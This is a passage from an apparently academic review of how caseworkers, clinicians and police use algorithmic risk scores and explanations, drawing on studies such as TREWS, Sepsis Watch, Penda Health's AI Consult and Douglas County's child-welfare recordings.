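The argument shows that rules need not remove discretion, but it doesn't show how much survives. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, which draws mainly on research about teachers and social workers, separates discretion over rules, tasks and values. It concludes that professionals' power to make their own rules had become much less influential than before. Researchers studying a tool should likewise ask which choices workers have lost. A screener may no longer be free to skip the score but may still decide what to ask the caller.

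Caseworkers' discretion can also affect the data used to train models. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a checklist on which caseworkers rate families, and compares the ratings with notes from the same investigations in a dataset built from 2,000 cases. When the notes described an unsafe home, the checklist recorded no risk on that point 31.5% of the time. For economic hardship, the figure was 27%. The mismatches don't prove that anyone was careless or manipulated the form, since the family's situation may have changed between the form and the notes. But a model trained only on the checklist will miss information that caseworkers recorded only in their notes.

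How well parents cooperated with the agency was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. The caseworker judged both cooperation and risk, so a bad relationship with a parent could have affected both ratings. Lipsky observed that workers favour cooperative clients. An algorithm trained on such ratings could carry that preference into new cases, and a feature attribution would then list "low cooperation" as though it were a fact about the parent.

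### Cases that fit no category

Alkhatib and Bernstein argue in *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019) that an algorithm making the kind of decisions Lipsky studied differs from a human official in how it handles cases unlike those it learned from. The official can consider what the rule is for and adjust its boundaries before deciding. The algorithm applies the boundaries it already has, and can improve only after someone notices the mistake and corrects the system. By then, the decision has already harmed the person. In one of their examples, YouTube's automated system withheld advertising income from videos by LGBT creators that broke no rule.

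Decision support tools avoid this problem only if the person making the final decision notices that the case is unusual. A typical feature attribution does not show when the model was trained on few similar families. Lipsky's evidence also suggests that humans have less of an advantage over algorithms here. The legal-aid lawyers could have reflected on an unusual case, but their forms and interruptions made them unlikely to hear about it. An observer should therefore look for moments when a worker pauses over an odd case, and check whether the worker had time to act on it and was allowed to under the rules.

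*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena et al., 2021) offers a way to organise such observations. Saxena and colleagues drew the framework from earlier research and applied it to eight months of ethnography at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. Its three parts are human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making. When a caseworker follows a score, the caseworker may agree with it on professional grounds, a rule may make it hard to disagree, or the score may reflect something in the records that the caseworker had missed. An interview about trust in the tool would cover only part of this. The framework does not predict which explanation is right, so it works better as a guide to what to record than as a theory to test.

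### Where the theory does not apply

Lipsky says his analysis depends on the working conditions he describes. He notes that lawyers whose office gave them only four or five cases at a time would behave differently. Researchers should check that another workplace has these conditions before applying the theory to it.

Hospital radiologists fit Lipsky's theory only in part. They may have more scans than they can read comfortably, so they might well use a tool as a shortcut. But they rarely deal with patients directly, and finding disease on an image is a much clearer task than "protect children and preserve families". A later scan or biopsy can often show whether their reading was right. Shop staff who receive recommendations about stock or prices fit the theory even less. They hold no public authority, their customers can go elsewhere, and sales figures give managers a fairly good measure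 of results. They may ignore a recommendation because of local knowledge, sales targets or dislike of the software, and calling them street-level bureaucrats doesn't help explain why.

The theory also gives no reason to assume that workers who override a tool are protecting people from it. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that discretion lets workers respond to unforeseen circumstances but also produces unjustifiable differences between decisions. Outcome data are needed to determine whether overrides help on balance.

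Lipsky's account of public housing in Boston shows how badly discretion can work. In 1968 the housing authority tried to integrate its projects racially by adopting a rule that applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many staff objected, partly on behalf of the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told preferred applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Some project managers did not report vacancies, or showed unwanted applicants only the worst flats, and the plan failed.

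The veterans' doctors got round a rule to treat patients who needed care, and the housing staff used similar methods to keep the projects segregated. Both groups could have told an interviewer that they were using their judgement to help people. If investigators find that workers override a tool or adjust its inputs, they should therefore compare how those workers treat families in similar circumstances, including families of different races, before deciding that the workers' discretion is a safeguard.

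## Measuring whether clinicians read the explanation behind an alert

Lipsky's theory predicts that busy staff will skip an explanation that takes a minute to read. Hospitals are a good place to test this because their record systems log which pages staff open and when. Few researchers have done so. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of prediction models for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most often SHAP. Few of those studies connected the explanations to what clinicians did.

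### Six steps from an alert to a decision

For an explanation to change a decision, the software has to fire an alert and display it to someone who can act on it. That person then has to open the details, read them, understand them and decide differently as a result. Some people drop out at every step. If half continued at each of the last four steps, the explanation would change one decision in 16.

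| Step | Where to find evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The alert fires | System logs | Repeated alerts about one patient inflate the count |
| Someone who can act sees it | Display logs, observation | The alert may appear after the patient has left the room |
| That person opens the details | Click logs | A pop-up can force a click from someone who only wants to close it |
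| They read the details | Time on screen, eye tracking, observation | A page can stay open during a phone call |
| They understand them | Interviews about a recent case | People may overestimate what they understood, or work it out only when asked |
| They change the decision | The record before and after the alert | They may have been about to make the change anyway |

Even figures from the same step can be hard to compare. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* defines the "alert firing rate" as the number of times an alert fired divided by the number of times staff completed it. A reader could easily mistake this for alerts per day. The study's "completion rate" counts patient encounters, so a doctor who dismissed nine pop-ups and completed the tenth in the same encounter would score 100%.

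Hospital administrators and clinicians may also want different steps measured. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians wanted it to change care. A hospital could therefore report success using only evidence that the alerts had fired.

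### What clicks and seconds show

*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* measured dwell time, the time a page stays on the screen, for 616 alerts that primary-care doctors had opened. The alerts did not interrupt the doctors' work. After 208 of them (33.8%), the doctor went straight to the patient's record. The others stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds and a mean of 26.

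At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a doctor can read 60 words in 15 seconds. That is enough time to have read a short message in full and correctly decided that nothing needed doing, but not to have studied a long explanation with a chart. The mean is higher than the median because some alerts stayed open much longer, possibly while the doctor was doing something else.

Doctors went straight to the record after 28.1% of alerts that only gave information, 47.1% of those that recommended a test, and 54.8% of those that recommended a medication, though only 31 alerts recommended a medication. The log records what doctors do next, and a recommendation gives them something to do. The log doesn't show whether a doctor ignored an information-only alert or read it and moved on.

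Counts of page openings are similarly hard to interpret when the number of patients changes. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a model whose scores were displayed in a column of the patient list and in a separate report on each patient. Over three weeks in May and June 2020, scores appeared in 1,122 patient lists and clinicians opened 3,374 reports. The number of reports opened per day fell over the three weeks. The developers thought this might simply reflect a fall in the number of COVID-19 patients. Dividing each day's openings by the number of eligible patients that day would have helped to check this.

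Neither study counted openings of an explanation separately from the rest of the page. A hospital could count them by hiding the explanation behind a button, but the extra click would discourage some people from reading it. As a compromise, it could add the button for a small random group of staff and leave the explanation visible to everyone else. The group's clicks would give a low estimate of how many people want to see it.

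### Alert fatigue and override rates

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention among people who receive many alerts. According to *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, the idea comes from "alarm fatigue", which researchers observed in aviation and nuclear work, where false alarms were common. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes a bad case at Duke University's hospital, where an early sepsis warning popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

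A high override rate doesn't prove that staff are tired of alerts. If a tool fires 1,000 alerts and only 200 are for patients who have the condition, a clinician who judged every case perfectly would override the other 800, or 80%. To demonstrate fatigue, a researcher has to show that attention falls as alerts accumulate. One test is whether the same clinicians are more likely to override a correct alert after a long run of alerts than after a short one.

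Timing can also affect how often staff override alerts. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* reports how staff at an English hospital responded to 119 alerts while researchers watched. The staff overrode most of them, but were significantly less likely to override reminders about preventing blood clots when these appeared outside ward rounds. During a round, the team moves from bed to bed and may have no time to deal with a reminder. The study was small and did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate. The researchers also acknowledge that being watched may have changed how staff behaved.

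### TREWS: using a tool without studying its reasons

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis. Its page lists the measurements the model used and puts a star beside the most important ones, a simple form of feature attribution. The software chooses the stars by replacing each value in turn with the average for all patients and recalculating the risk. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 40%, and it falls to 25% when the software substitutes an average value for lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis. The importance of lactate would then be 15 points, but clinicians see only the star.

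Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed hospital, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. Most could not explain how it differed from the older rule-based alert, and some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had passed fixed thresholds. They said knowing the model's reasoning about a particular patient would not change their decision, and they had little time to explore features such as the stars. They trusted TREWS anyway, because they had watched it work, because colleagues or department heads recommended it, and because they knew how the developers had tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled those in the emergency department.

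Over two years at five hospitals, staff entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so they were not automatically agreeing with the tool.

The design of TREWS may partly explain why the stars mattered so little. At clinicians' request, the developers had the tool send an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so a physician could usually go to the bedside and look for evidence of sepsis. A hotline screener can't check a score about the next two years of a child's life in the same way. The finding may therefore not apply to tools whose predictions can't be verified until much later.

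It also rests on self-reports from 20 people, and Henry and colleagues did not log who looked at the stars. Other clinicians have told interviewers the opposite. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, users of CONCERN, a tool that warns when a hospital patient may be deteriorating, wanted to know how the model worked in general and what had raised each patient's score. The heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised SHAP charts, although one first had to ask what a SHAP value was. Interviewees who like a chart may still not open it on a busy shift, and some TREWS users may have glanced at the stars more often than they remembered.

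### Sepsis Watch: an explanation by telephone

After its pop-up warning failed, Duke tried a new tool called Sepsis Watch. It calculated a risk score for each emergency patient every hour, using a neural network that the developers made no attempt to explain. Patients with a risk above 60% appeared in red on an iPad. At that threshold, about one alert in five was correct. A nurse from the hospital's rapid-response team watched the iPad and phoned the emergency physician about each high-risk patient. The physician decided whether to treat for sepsis and never saw the screen.

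An independently funded anthropologist studied the project through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Nurses had started reading the patient's record before phoning the physician so that they could answer questions, a step the designers had not planned. As a result, physicians heard reasons based on the patient's condition, which they could check, instead of reasons based on the model. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision must be explainable even though a model's output need not be, and that somebody has to connect the two. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this "repair work" because it fits a new technology into a workplace that the technology would otherwise disrupt.

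The physicians who made the decisions did not appear in Sepsis Watch's logs, so anyone who studied only those logs would have misunderstood the tool. A better study would combine logs of the nurses' access to patient records with observation of the phone calls between nurses and physicians. The calls are also worth observing because the nurse chose what to tell the physician, who could not check it against the screen.

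The case shows that staff can work with an unexplained model if the hospital provides people to interpret the model's output. It doesn't show that an explanation would have been useless, because no group of nurses had one. Sendak and colleagues were also describing their own tool, and they report that staff may have trusted the model too much at first. They gave clinicians a one-page "Model Facts" sheet that listed test results and warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation. The sheet helped staff judge the tool in general, but not a particular alert.

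### AI Consult: from a button to a pop-up

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has used AI Consult since 2024. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult uses a language model to read the officer's notes and comment on possible mistakes, so its explanations are sentences about the patient.

In the first version, officers had to press a button to get advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026) found that they pressed it in 21.7% of 258,106 patient episodes between February and October 2024, with use rising from 4% to 47%. Interviews and focus groups with 42 staff indicated that officers were more likely to ask for help with cases they considered complex. The researchers warn that overconfident officers will ask too rarely, because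 they have no reason to press the button when they haven't noticed a problem.

When officers did receive advice, they did not always judge it well. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model's treatment guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of them, yet officers left their notes unchanged in 62%. The reviewers found 115 harmful recommendations, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. A researcher who took every changed note as a sign of careful reading would have counted many of these mistakes as successes.

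The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the notes automatically. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice the officer may ignore, and a red pop-up appears when the officer must acknowledge the alert before continuing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how a yellow alert helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. It advised her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent him home, so she presumably would not have pressed a button to ask for advice.

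In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied this version over 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to it. For the rest, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without displaying them. The researchers could then compare how often each group finished a visit with a red warning unresolved, which they call "left in red".

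At first, officers with and without the tool left almost the same share of visits in red, 35–40%. Officers with the tool were supposed to acknowledge the pop-ups, so a count of acknowledgements could have made the system look successful. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers may not have seen the alerts, may not have read them, or may have read them and disagreed.

The team found part of the answer by following officers at work in every clinic. The software had become slow, so advice often arrived too late, and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine. The team cut the average response time to under three seconds, coached officers to write notes during the visit, and told each officer how they ranked against their colleagues. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

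Shadow mode is the study's best feature because it shows what happened to similar warnings that nobody saw. But the faster software, the coaching and the rankings arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The rankings may also have encouraged officers to write more just to clear the model's warnings. By the end, a typical note was 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the group without it. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the treatment was left in red, compared with 33.6% of those where it was left in green. The measure is therefore informative, but the physicians found no serious error in about a third of the treatments left in red. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

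Officers may also have learned from the advice. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. An officer who remembers last month's warning about an antibiotic can act on it without opening anything, which a click log would record as a decline in use.

Direct feedback was a less useful measure. Officers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 12.5% of 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of these ratings were positive. They may have read and liked many of the unrated responses, or never looked at them.

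A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), added no incentives to use the tool. A panel of Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Officers followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. At least 289 of these involved partial adherence, since officers followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases. As with the sepsis-dosing tool, a yes-or-no measure would miss cases of partial adherence.

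An expert who judges a case afterwards may not know that a patient refused an injection or that the pharmacy had run out of a drug. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read feedback from a language model, and revised the plan if they wished. Physicians at the clinic, who examined and treated the same patients, then judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. This design records each change of decision directly, but it also alters the work, because someone who has to write a full plan before seeing any advice may think more carefully than usual.

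### Bad timing or reasonable trust?

There are two main accounts of why clinicians leave explanations unread. According to the timing account, they would use an explanation if it arrived at the right moment and was easy to read. Penda's experience supports this. An early design checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. The team changed the software to check each section of the notes as soon as the officer finished it.

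On the trust account, clinicians skip explanations because they have better reasons to rely on a tool, such as published tests, their own experience and the opinion of colleagues. Sendak and colleagues point out that doctors already act on blood tests without knowing how the laboratory produces the result. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) found similar attitudes when they interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Several trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and some expected junior staff to need explanations most. The researchers concluded that explanations matter less as clinicians become familiar with a tool. But the clinicians were discussing a prototype, so the study could not observe whether their use of explanations declined.

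The comparison with blood tests is imperfect because a model can be accurate on average and still fail for a particular kind of patient, and clinicians can't tell from validation or a colleague's recommendation which alert is wrong. The harmful advice in Penda's notes suggests that clinicians don't always notice when an alert is wrong. It is unclear whether an explanation would help them notice, since the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment did not protect clinicians from biased models.

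The halving of the left-in-red rate at Penda fits both accounts, because the team made the advice faster and also had respected colleagues recommend it. Other kinds of evidence could distinguish between the two accounts.

| Evidence to collect | Expected if timing is the problem | Expected if clinicians reasonably rely on other things |
|---|---|---|
| Display the explanation at the moment of decision, with no click needed | Reading rises and stays high | Reading rises briefly, if at all |
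| Compare quiet and busy shifts | People read more on quiet shifts | Workload makes little difference |
| Follow new users for a year | Reading stays low from the start | Reading starts high and falls as the tool proves accurate |
| Announce a fault or a new version of the model | Little change | Reading rises for a while |
| Examine alerts that later proved wrong | People who skipped the explanation accepted errors it would have exposed | They caught the errors by examining the patient or asking a colleague |

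The last row matters most because it bears on whether leaving the explanation unread harms anyone. Both accounts may be partly right in the same hospital, for instance if senior doctors don't need the explanation and junior ones don't have time to read it. The same question arises when child-welfare teams ignore a predicted probability or radiologists set aside an AI result.

### How low readership hides an effect

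Few readers also make an explanation hard to test. In an invented example, a hospital adds an explanation to an alert for 1,000 users, and 30 of them read it. Reading it raises the share of correct decisions from 50% to 60%, while the other 970 users decide as before. The intention-to-treat effect is the share who read the explanation multiplied by the effect of reading it:

0.03 × 10 percentage points = 0.3 percentage points.

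A trial would therefore have to distinguish 50.3% from 50%. Suppose that its designers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If d is the difference between the groups as a proportion, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / d² = 3.92 / d²

people who make one decision each. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

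| Share who read the explanation | Average effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | about 392 |
| 50% | 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 10% | 1 point | about 39,200 |
| 3% | 0.3 points | about 436,000 |

Because the formula divides by the square of d, a trial with 3% readership needs about 1,100 times as many people as one in which everyone reads the explanation. A real trial would usually need even more, since decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5.

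Their trial also shows that a study needs many more participants when the outcome is rare. It was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but not a modest improvement. Failures occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was not statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The number is so large mainly because failures are rare, but officers who follow only part of the advice also reduce any effect.

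A hospital that wants to know what it will gain by adding an explanation to an alert should use the intention-to-treat effect, since most of its staff may not read the explanation either. A researcher who wants to know whether reading the explanation helps should increase readership before running a trial. In the invented example, raising readership from 3% to 30% would cut the number of participants needed per group from 436,000 to about 4,360.

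Comparing the 30 readers with the 970 non-readers would be much easier, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Careful clinicians may be more likely to open the explanation, which would make it look more helpful than it is. If clinicians open it mainly for difficult cases, where mistakes are more common, a helpful explanation could appear to cause errors.

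## Recording what teams say about a risk score

When a group makes a decision, its members have to explain their reasons to one another, so a researcher can record reasoning that click logs don't contain. Wildeman and three colleagues did this in Douglas County, Colorado, where child-welfare staff meet each morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. They analysed discussions of 207 reports, recorded soon after the county introduced a risk score in 2019, and found only two decisions that changed because the score was high.

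### The meeting and the screen

In Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, each RED team (short for "read, evaluate, direct") has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, drawn from a pool of about 40 staff whose assignments change daily. According to *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), these teams handled roughly 85% of reports. The rest included emergencies that could not wait for a meeting.

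A team looks up the family's history in child-welfare and court records, reads the new report, discusses it and reaches a preliminary decision. The county randomly assigned some teams to open the Decision Aide at that point. Like the Allegheny tool, it predicts removal from home within two years. The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 on a dial, next to a chart of the predicted placement rate (the share of children removed) at each score. It listed no contributing factors.

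The county had considered showing the score before the discussion. This would have saved time and made it harder for staff to use the score only to confirm a decision, but some people worried that teams would screen in every high-scoring report without further thought. After testing both orders in a four-week trial, the county chose to show the score after the discussion.

Because the team states its decision before seeing the score, a researcher can identify any later change from the recording. This order may also have made changes less likely, since people who have just agreed on a decision have a reason to defend it. Measuring this effect would require recording some teams that saw the score first.

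### What recordings add to interviews

About three months before the launch, the tool's developers held mock meetings in which staff worked through past cases. They made a decision, saw the score, discussed whether to change their minds, and then learned what had happened to the family. The staff strongly agreed that the scores helped them think more critically, and several times pointed out how their thinking would have differed without a score.

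Staff were probably sincere about this, even though the score rarely changed a decision in the real meetings. The mock meetings included cases where the score had conflicted with the original decision. Staff also learned how each case turned out, which nobody knows during a real meeting, so they could see when the score had reflected something they had missed.

For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) relied mostly on accounts given after the fact. At two county agencies, they conducted 26 interviews, observed the tool in use seven times, and discussed their findings with 39 people in 11 focus groups. Supervisors in particular called the tool a compelling source of information and accountability. Practitioners also said its output fitted poorly with the content of reports and was hard to use in a group.

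Later accounts are unlikely to show what a team did with a particular risk score, because people who dismissed it in a few seconds may not remember it. A recording preserves the team's response and what people said just before it.

The Douglas County recordings had practical problems that another team could avoid. The county filmed 52 meetings but saved only 41 of the recordings properly. The researchers could tell speakers apart within a meeting by details such as clothing, but could not follow anyone from one meeting to the next. If the same complaint came up in six meetings, it might have come from six caseworkers or from one who attended all six. Having each participant state a code number at the start would have solved this, but it would also have reminded them of the camera, which may already have affected what they said.

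### Coding the transcripts

Research assistants first marked how long each stage of the discussion took, and senior researchers settled any differences. Teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on a report, ranging from 1 to 40. On average, 3.06 minutes went to the family's history, 4.51 to the new report and 2.84 to the initial discussion. That leaves about 1.7 minutes for everything else, including the score when the team had one.

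The researchers then labelled the remarks without a fixed list of categories and grouped the labels into themes. They did this twice, independently, and used written memos to resolve disagreements. The remarks below come from the transcripts, but the labels are invented to show how the method works.

| Remark about a score | Possible label | Possible theme |
|---|---|---|
| A low score "makes sense" after a decision to screen out | Score matches decision | Agreement accepted |
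| A 12 is "a very neutral number" | Score gives no direction | Middling score dismissed |
| A score is high "probably because of the alcohol" | Guess about the model's weights | Disagreement explained away |

The last remark would need a different theme if the team had already decided to investigate, because there would be no disagreement to explain. Coders therefore need to know the team's preliminary decision. Ideally, they would write it down before reading what came after the score, since knowing the outcome could make the team's first view seem firmer or weaker than it was.

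Wildeman's team published its coding procedure, but its agreement with the county forbids sharing the transcripts and requires the researchers to destroy them eventually. Other researchers can examine the method but can't code the same conversations to see whether they find the same themes.

### Scores that agreed with the team

When a team had decided to screen a report out and the score was low, or to investigate and the score was high, staff noted the match and moved on. One caseworker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". The researchers found no case of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team.

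### Scores in the middle

Staff found middling scores frustrating. One team could not decide whether the evidence in a complicated report justified an investigation, so it looked to the score for help and got an 8. A caseworker remarked that the 8 roughly matched how the team already felt. Another caseworker did not know what a 12 meant, and a third called such scores "useless". Teams had to decide yes or no on each report, and the county had no rule for turning an 8 or a 12 into either answer.

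The placement rates could have given these numbers some meaning. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of entering out-of-home care within two years, although an 8 looks nearly halfway up the 20-point scale. Even among children who scored 20, the rate was only 35%.

The scale was also less neutral than it looked because, as in Allegheny County, it is a ranking. A 12 is slightly above the middle for children across the Denver area, but a child in Douglas County with a 12 ranked higher among local children, since families there have lower risks than in the wider area.

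In the recorded discussions, teams reasoned only from the score and not from the predicted rates, though someone may have looked silently at the chart. Wildeman and colleagues suggest that the large number on the dial may have drawn all the attention, or that the rates in the middle of the scale were too similar to seem useful. The second explanation is less convincing for the score of 8, because "under 5%" is informative even if a 7 would have meant much the same.

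Even with the chart, a team would have had to decide how high a chance of removal justified an investigation, and no team in the transcripts tried to set such a threshold. The county could have set one for everybody, but it had told staff that no score required a particular response.

### Scores that disagreed with the team

Disagreement with the score should have been common. When the developers calculated scores for reports from 2016 and early 2017, they found that the county had investigated 46% of children with the lowest score and screened out over 40% of those with the highest. Many decisions would therefore have changed if users had found the scores persuasive.

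Staff engaged most with a score when it surprised them. Some teams made a game of guessing it. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, and asked whether the family had much history. After hearing that the history was not too bad, the caseworker stuck with 8.

Teams usually explained the difference by faulting the tool, often for relying too much on the past. One team closed a report with a score of 19, reasoning that the parents' problems were old and that the agency had already investigated them. In another case, a child had been hurt in a fight with the mother. The team wanted to investigate regardless of the score, and a caseworker guessed that it would have been a 1 if the family had no record. This criticism was largely fair because the model had no description of the current allegation, though it did include some facts from the new report, such as the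 number of alleged victims.

Staff also guessed that the model gave too much weight to certain facts, especially parents' drinking, allegations of sexual abuse and the involvement of young children. They had little to base this on. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only thing on record was a single drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records at all. Of its 460 variables, 218 concerned public benefits, which do not appear among the guesses that the researchers describe. (A large number of variables does not necessarily mean a large influence, since the modelling method sets the weights of many to zero.)

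Third, teams complained that the tool lacked context. They justified four decisions to screen out by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had been sent to a substance-abuse counsellor. In another case, they argued that the score counted old allegations against a biological parent, even though the child was staying overnight with the other parent's new partner.

In one case, the team screened out a report alleging that a boy was neglected and poorly supervised, despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the score was inflated because the tool missed the nuances of parenting. Nothing suggested that the boy was malnourished, he had soap to wash with, even if only in small pieces, and he had eventually made it home from school that day.

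These are reasons to think that the new allegation was not very serious, and they may well have justified closing the report. But they are not evidence that the score of 19 was wrong, because it was a prediction about the next two years, calculated mainly from the family's records. The family could have been at high risk even if the allegation was too weak to investigate. The county's training had covered this distinction, but the caseworker treated the score as a competing judgement of the same report, so defending the decision meant rejecting the score. In the county's decision records, this case would look like any other override of a 19.

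### The two decisions that changed

In one of the two cases, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider some cuts on the child. The cuts could have come from scratching, but nobody had ruled out abuse. In the other case, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open report about the child. The score was 20, and a caseworker was uncomfortable with taking no further action. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open report and proposed combining the two into one investigation.

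In both cases, the score gave someone a reason to return to a doubt about evidence the team had already read, rather than supplying a missing fact. Both changes were towards more intervention, which fits the slight rise in investigations of high-risk cases that the researchers found in the county's larger trial.

Two cases are too few to give a precise rate. If half of the 207 reports came with a score, the share of decisions that changed would be about 2%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The share of disagreements in which the team gave way would be more useful, and it must be higher because teams could only give way when they disagreed. The overall pattern is still clear, since the researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions.

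The county planned for managers to review reports that teams wanted to close despite high scores. One team that had decided to screen out a report worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". A score could therefore have affected a family after the meeting even if the team was not persuaded by it, and a recording of the meeting would not show this.

### The Dutch police experiment

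*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how police officers respond to advice that agrees or conflicts with their professional judgement. In an online survey, 124 Dutch officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. An imitation AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had used interviews with other officers to design one location that fit police intuition and one that went against it. For example, cash-machine robbers usually escape by motorway, so officers would expect to wait near one.

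The researchers randomly varied which location the system recommended and whether it gave a reason. The reason for the motorway location was that robbers often flee that way. The reason for the other was that it would block the suspects' route into a neighbouring town. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7, with these average results across 294 responses:

| Recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
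|---|---|---|
| Against police intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with police intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |

In the statistical analysis, agreement with officers' intuition raised trust by 0.38 points. Explanations raised it by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Selten and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters far more than explanations, but their data can't establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from −0.13 to 0.40, so that effect could be as large as the estimated effect of agreement. Officers also gave unexpected advice an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, so on average they did not reject it.

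The odds that an officer followed a recommendation rose by about 28% with each extra point of trust in it. This does not show that the advice changed anyone's choice, because an officer who already preferred the motorway would follow a recommendation to go there. The study included a group that received no advice, but the analysis left it out. In Douglas County, by contrast, the transcripts contain the decision each team made before it saw the score.

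In later work on policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations given as text, pictures or both with retired police officers and members of the public. Using both increased the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions, and no format helped people trust the system to the right degree. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that the value of an explanation depends on the person, the task and the organisation.

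### Agreement, judgement and bias

The experiment and the transcripts both indicate that people are more receptive to advice that confirms what they already think. The experiment is better evidence that agreement causes this, because the researchers assigned agreement at random. In Douglas County, the reports on which the team and the tool agreed may just have been easier.

The transcripts show what the experiment could not. In the experiment, officers chose between two locations, so they never received anything like a middling score. They also answered alone, whereas both changed decisions in Douglas County began when one person voiced a doubt to colleagues. The survey measured how much officers trusted unwelcome advice but did not record how they argued against it.

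Both groups of researchers discuss whether workers favour their own views, and Selten and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias. But trusting advice more when it agrees with you can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose that a team makes the right decision 80% of the time, a tool 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the chance that both are right is

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 90%.

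When they disagree, the chance that the team is right is

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

The team should keep its decision in both situations, though with less confidence when the tool disagrees. In a difficult case, the team might have only a 60% chance of being right. If the tool is still right 70% of the time and disagrees, the team's chance of being right falls to 39%, and the team should change its decision.

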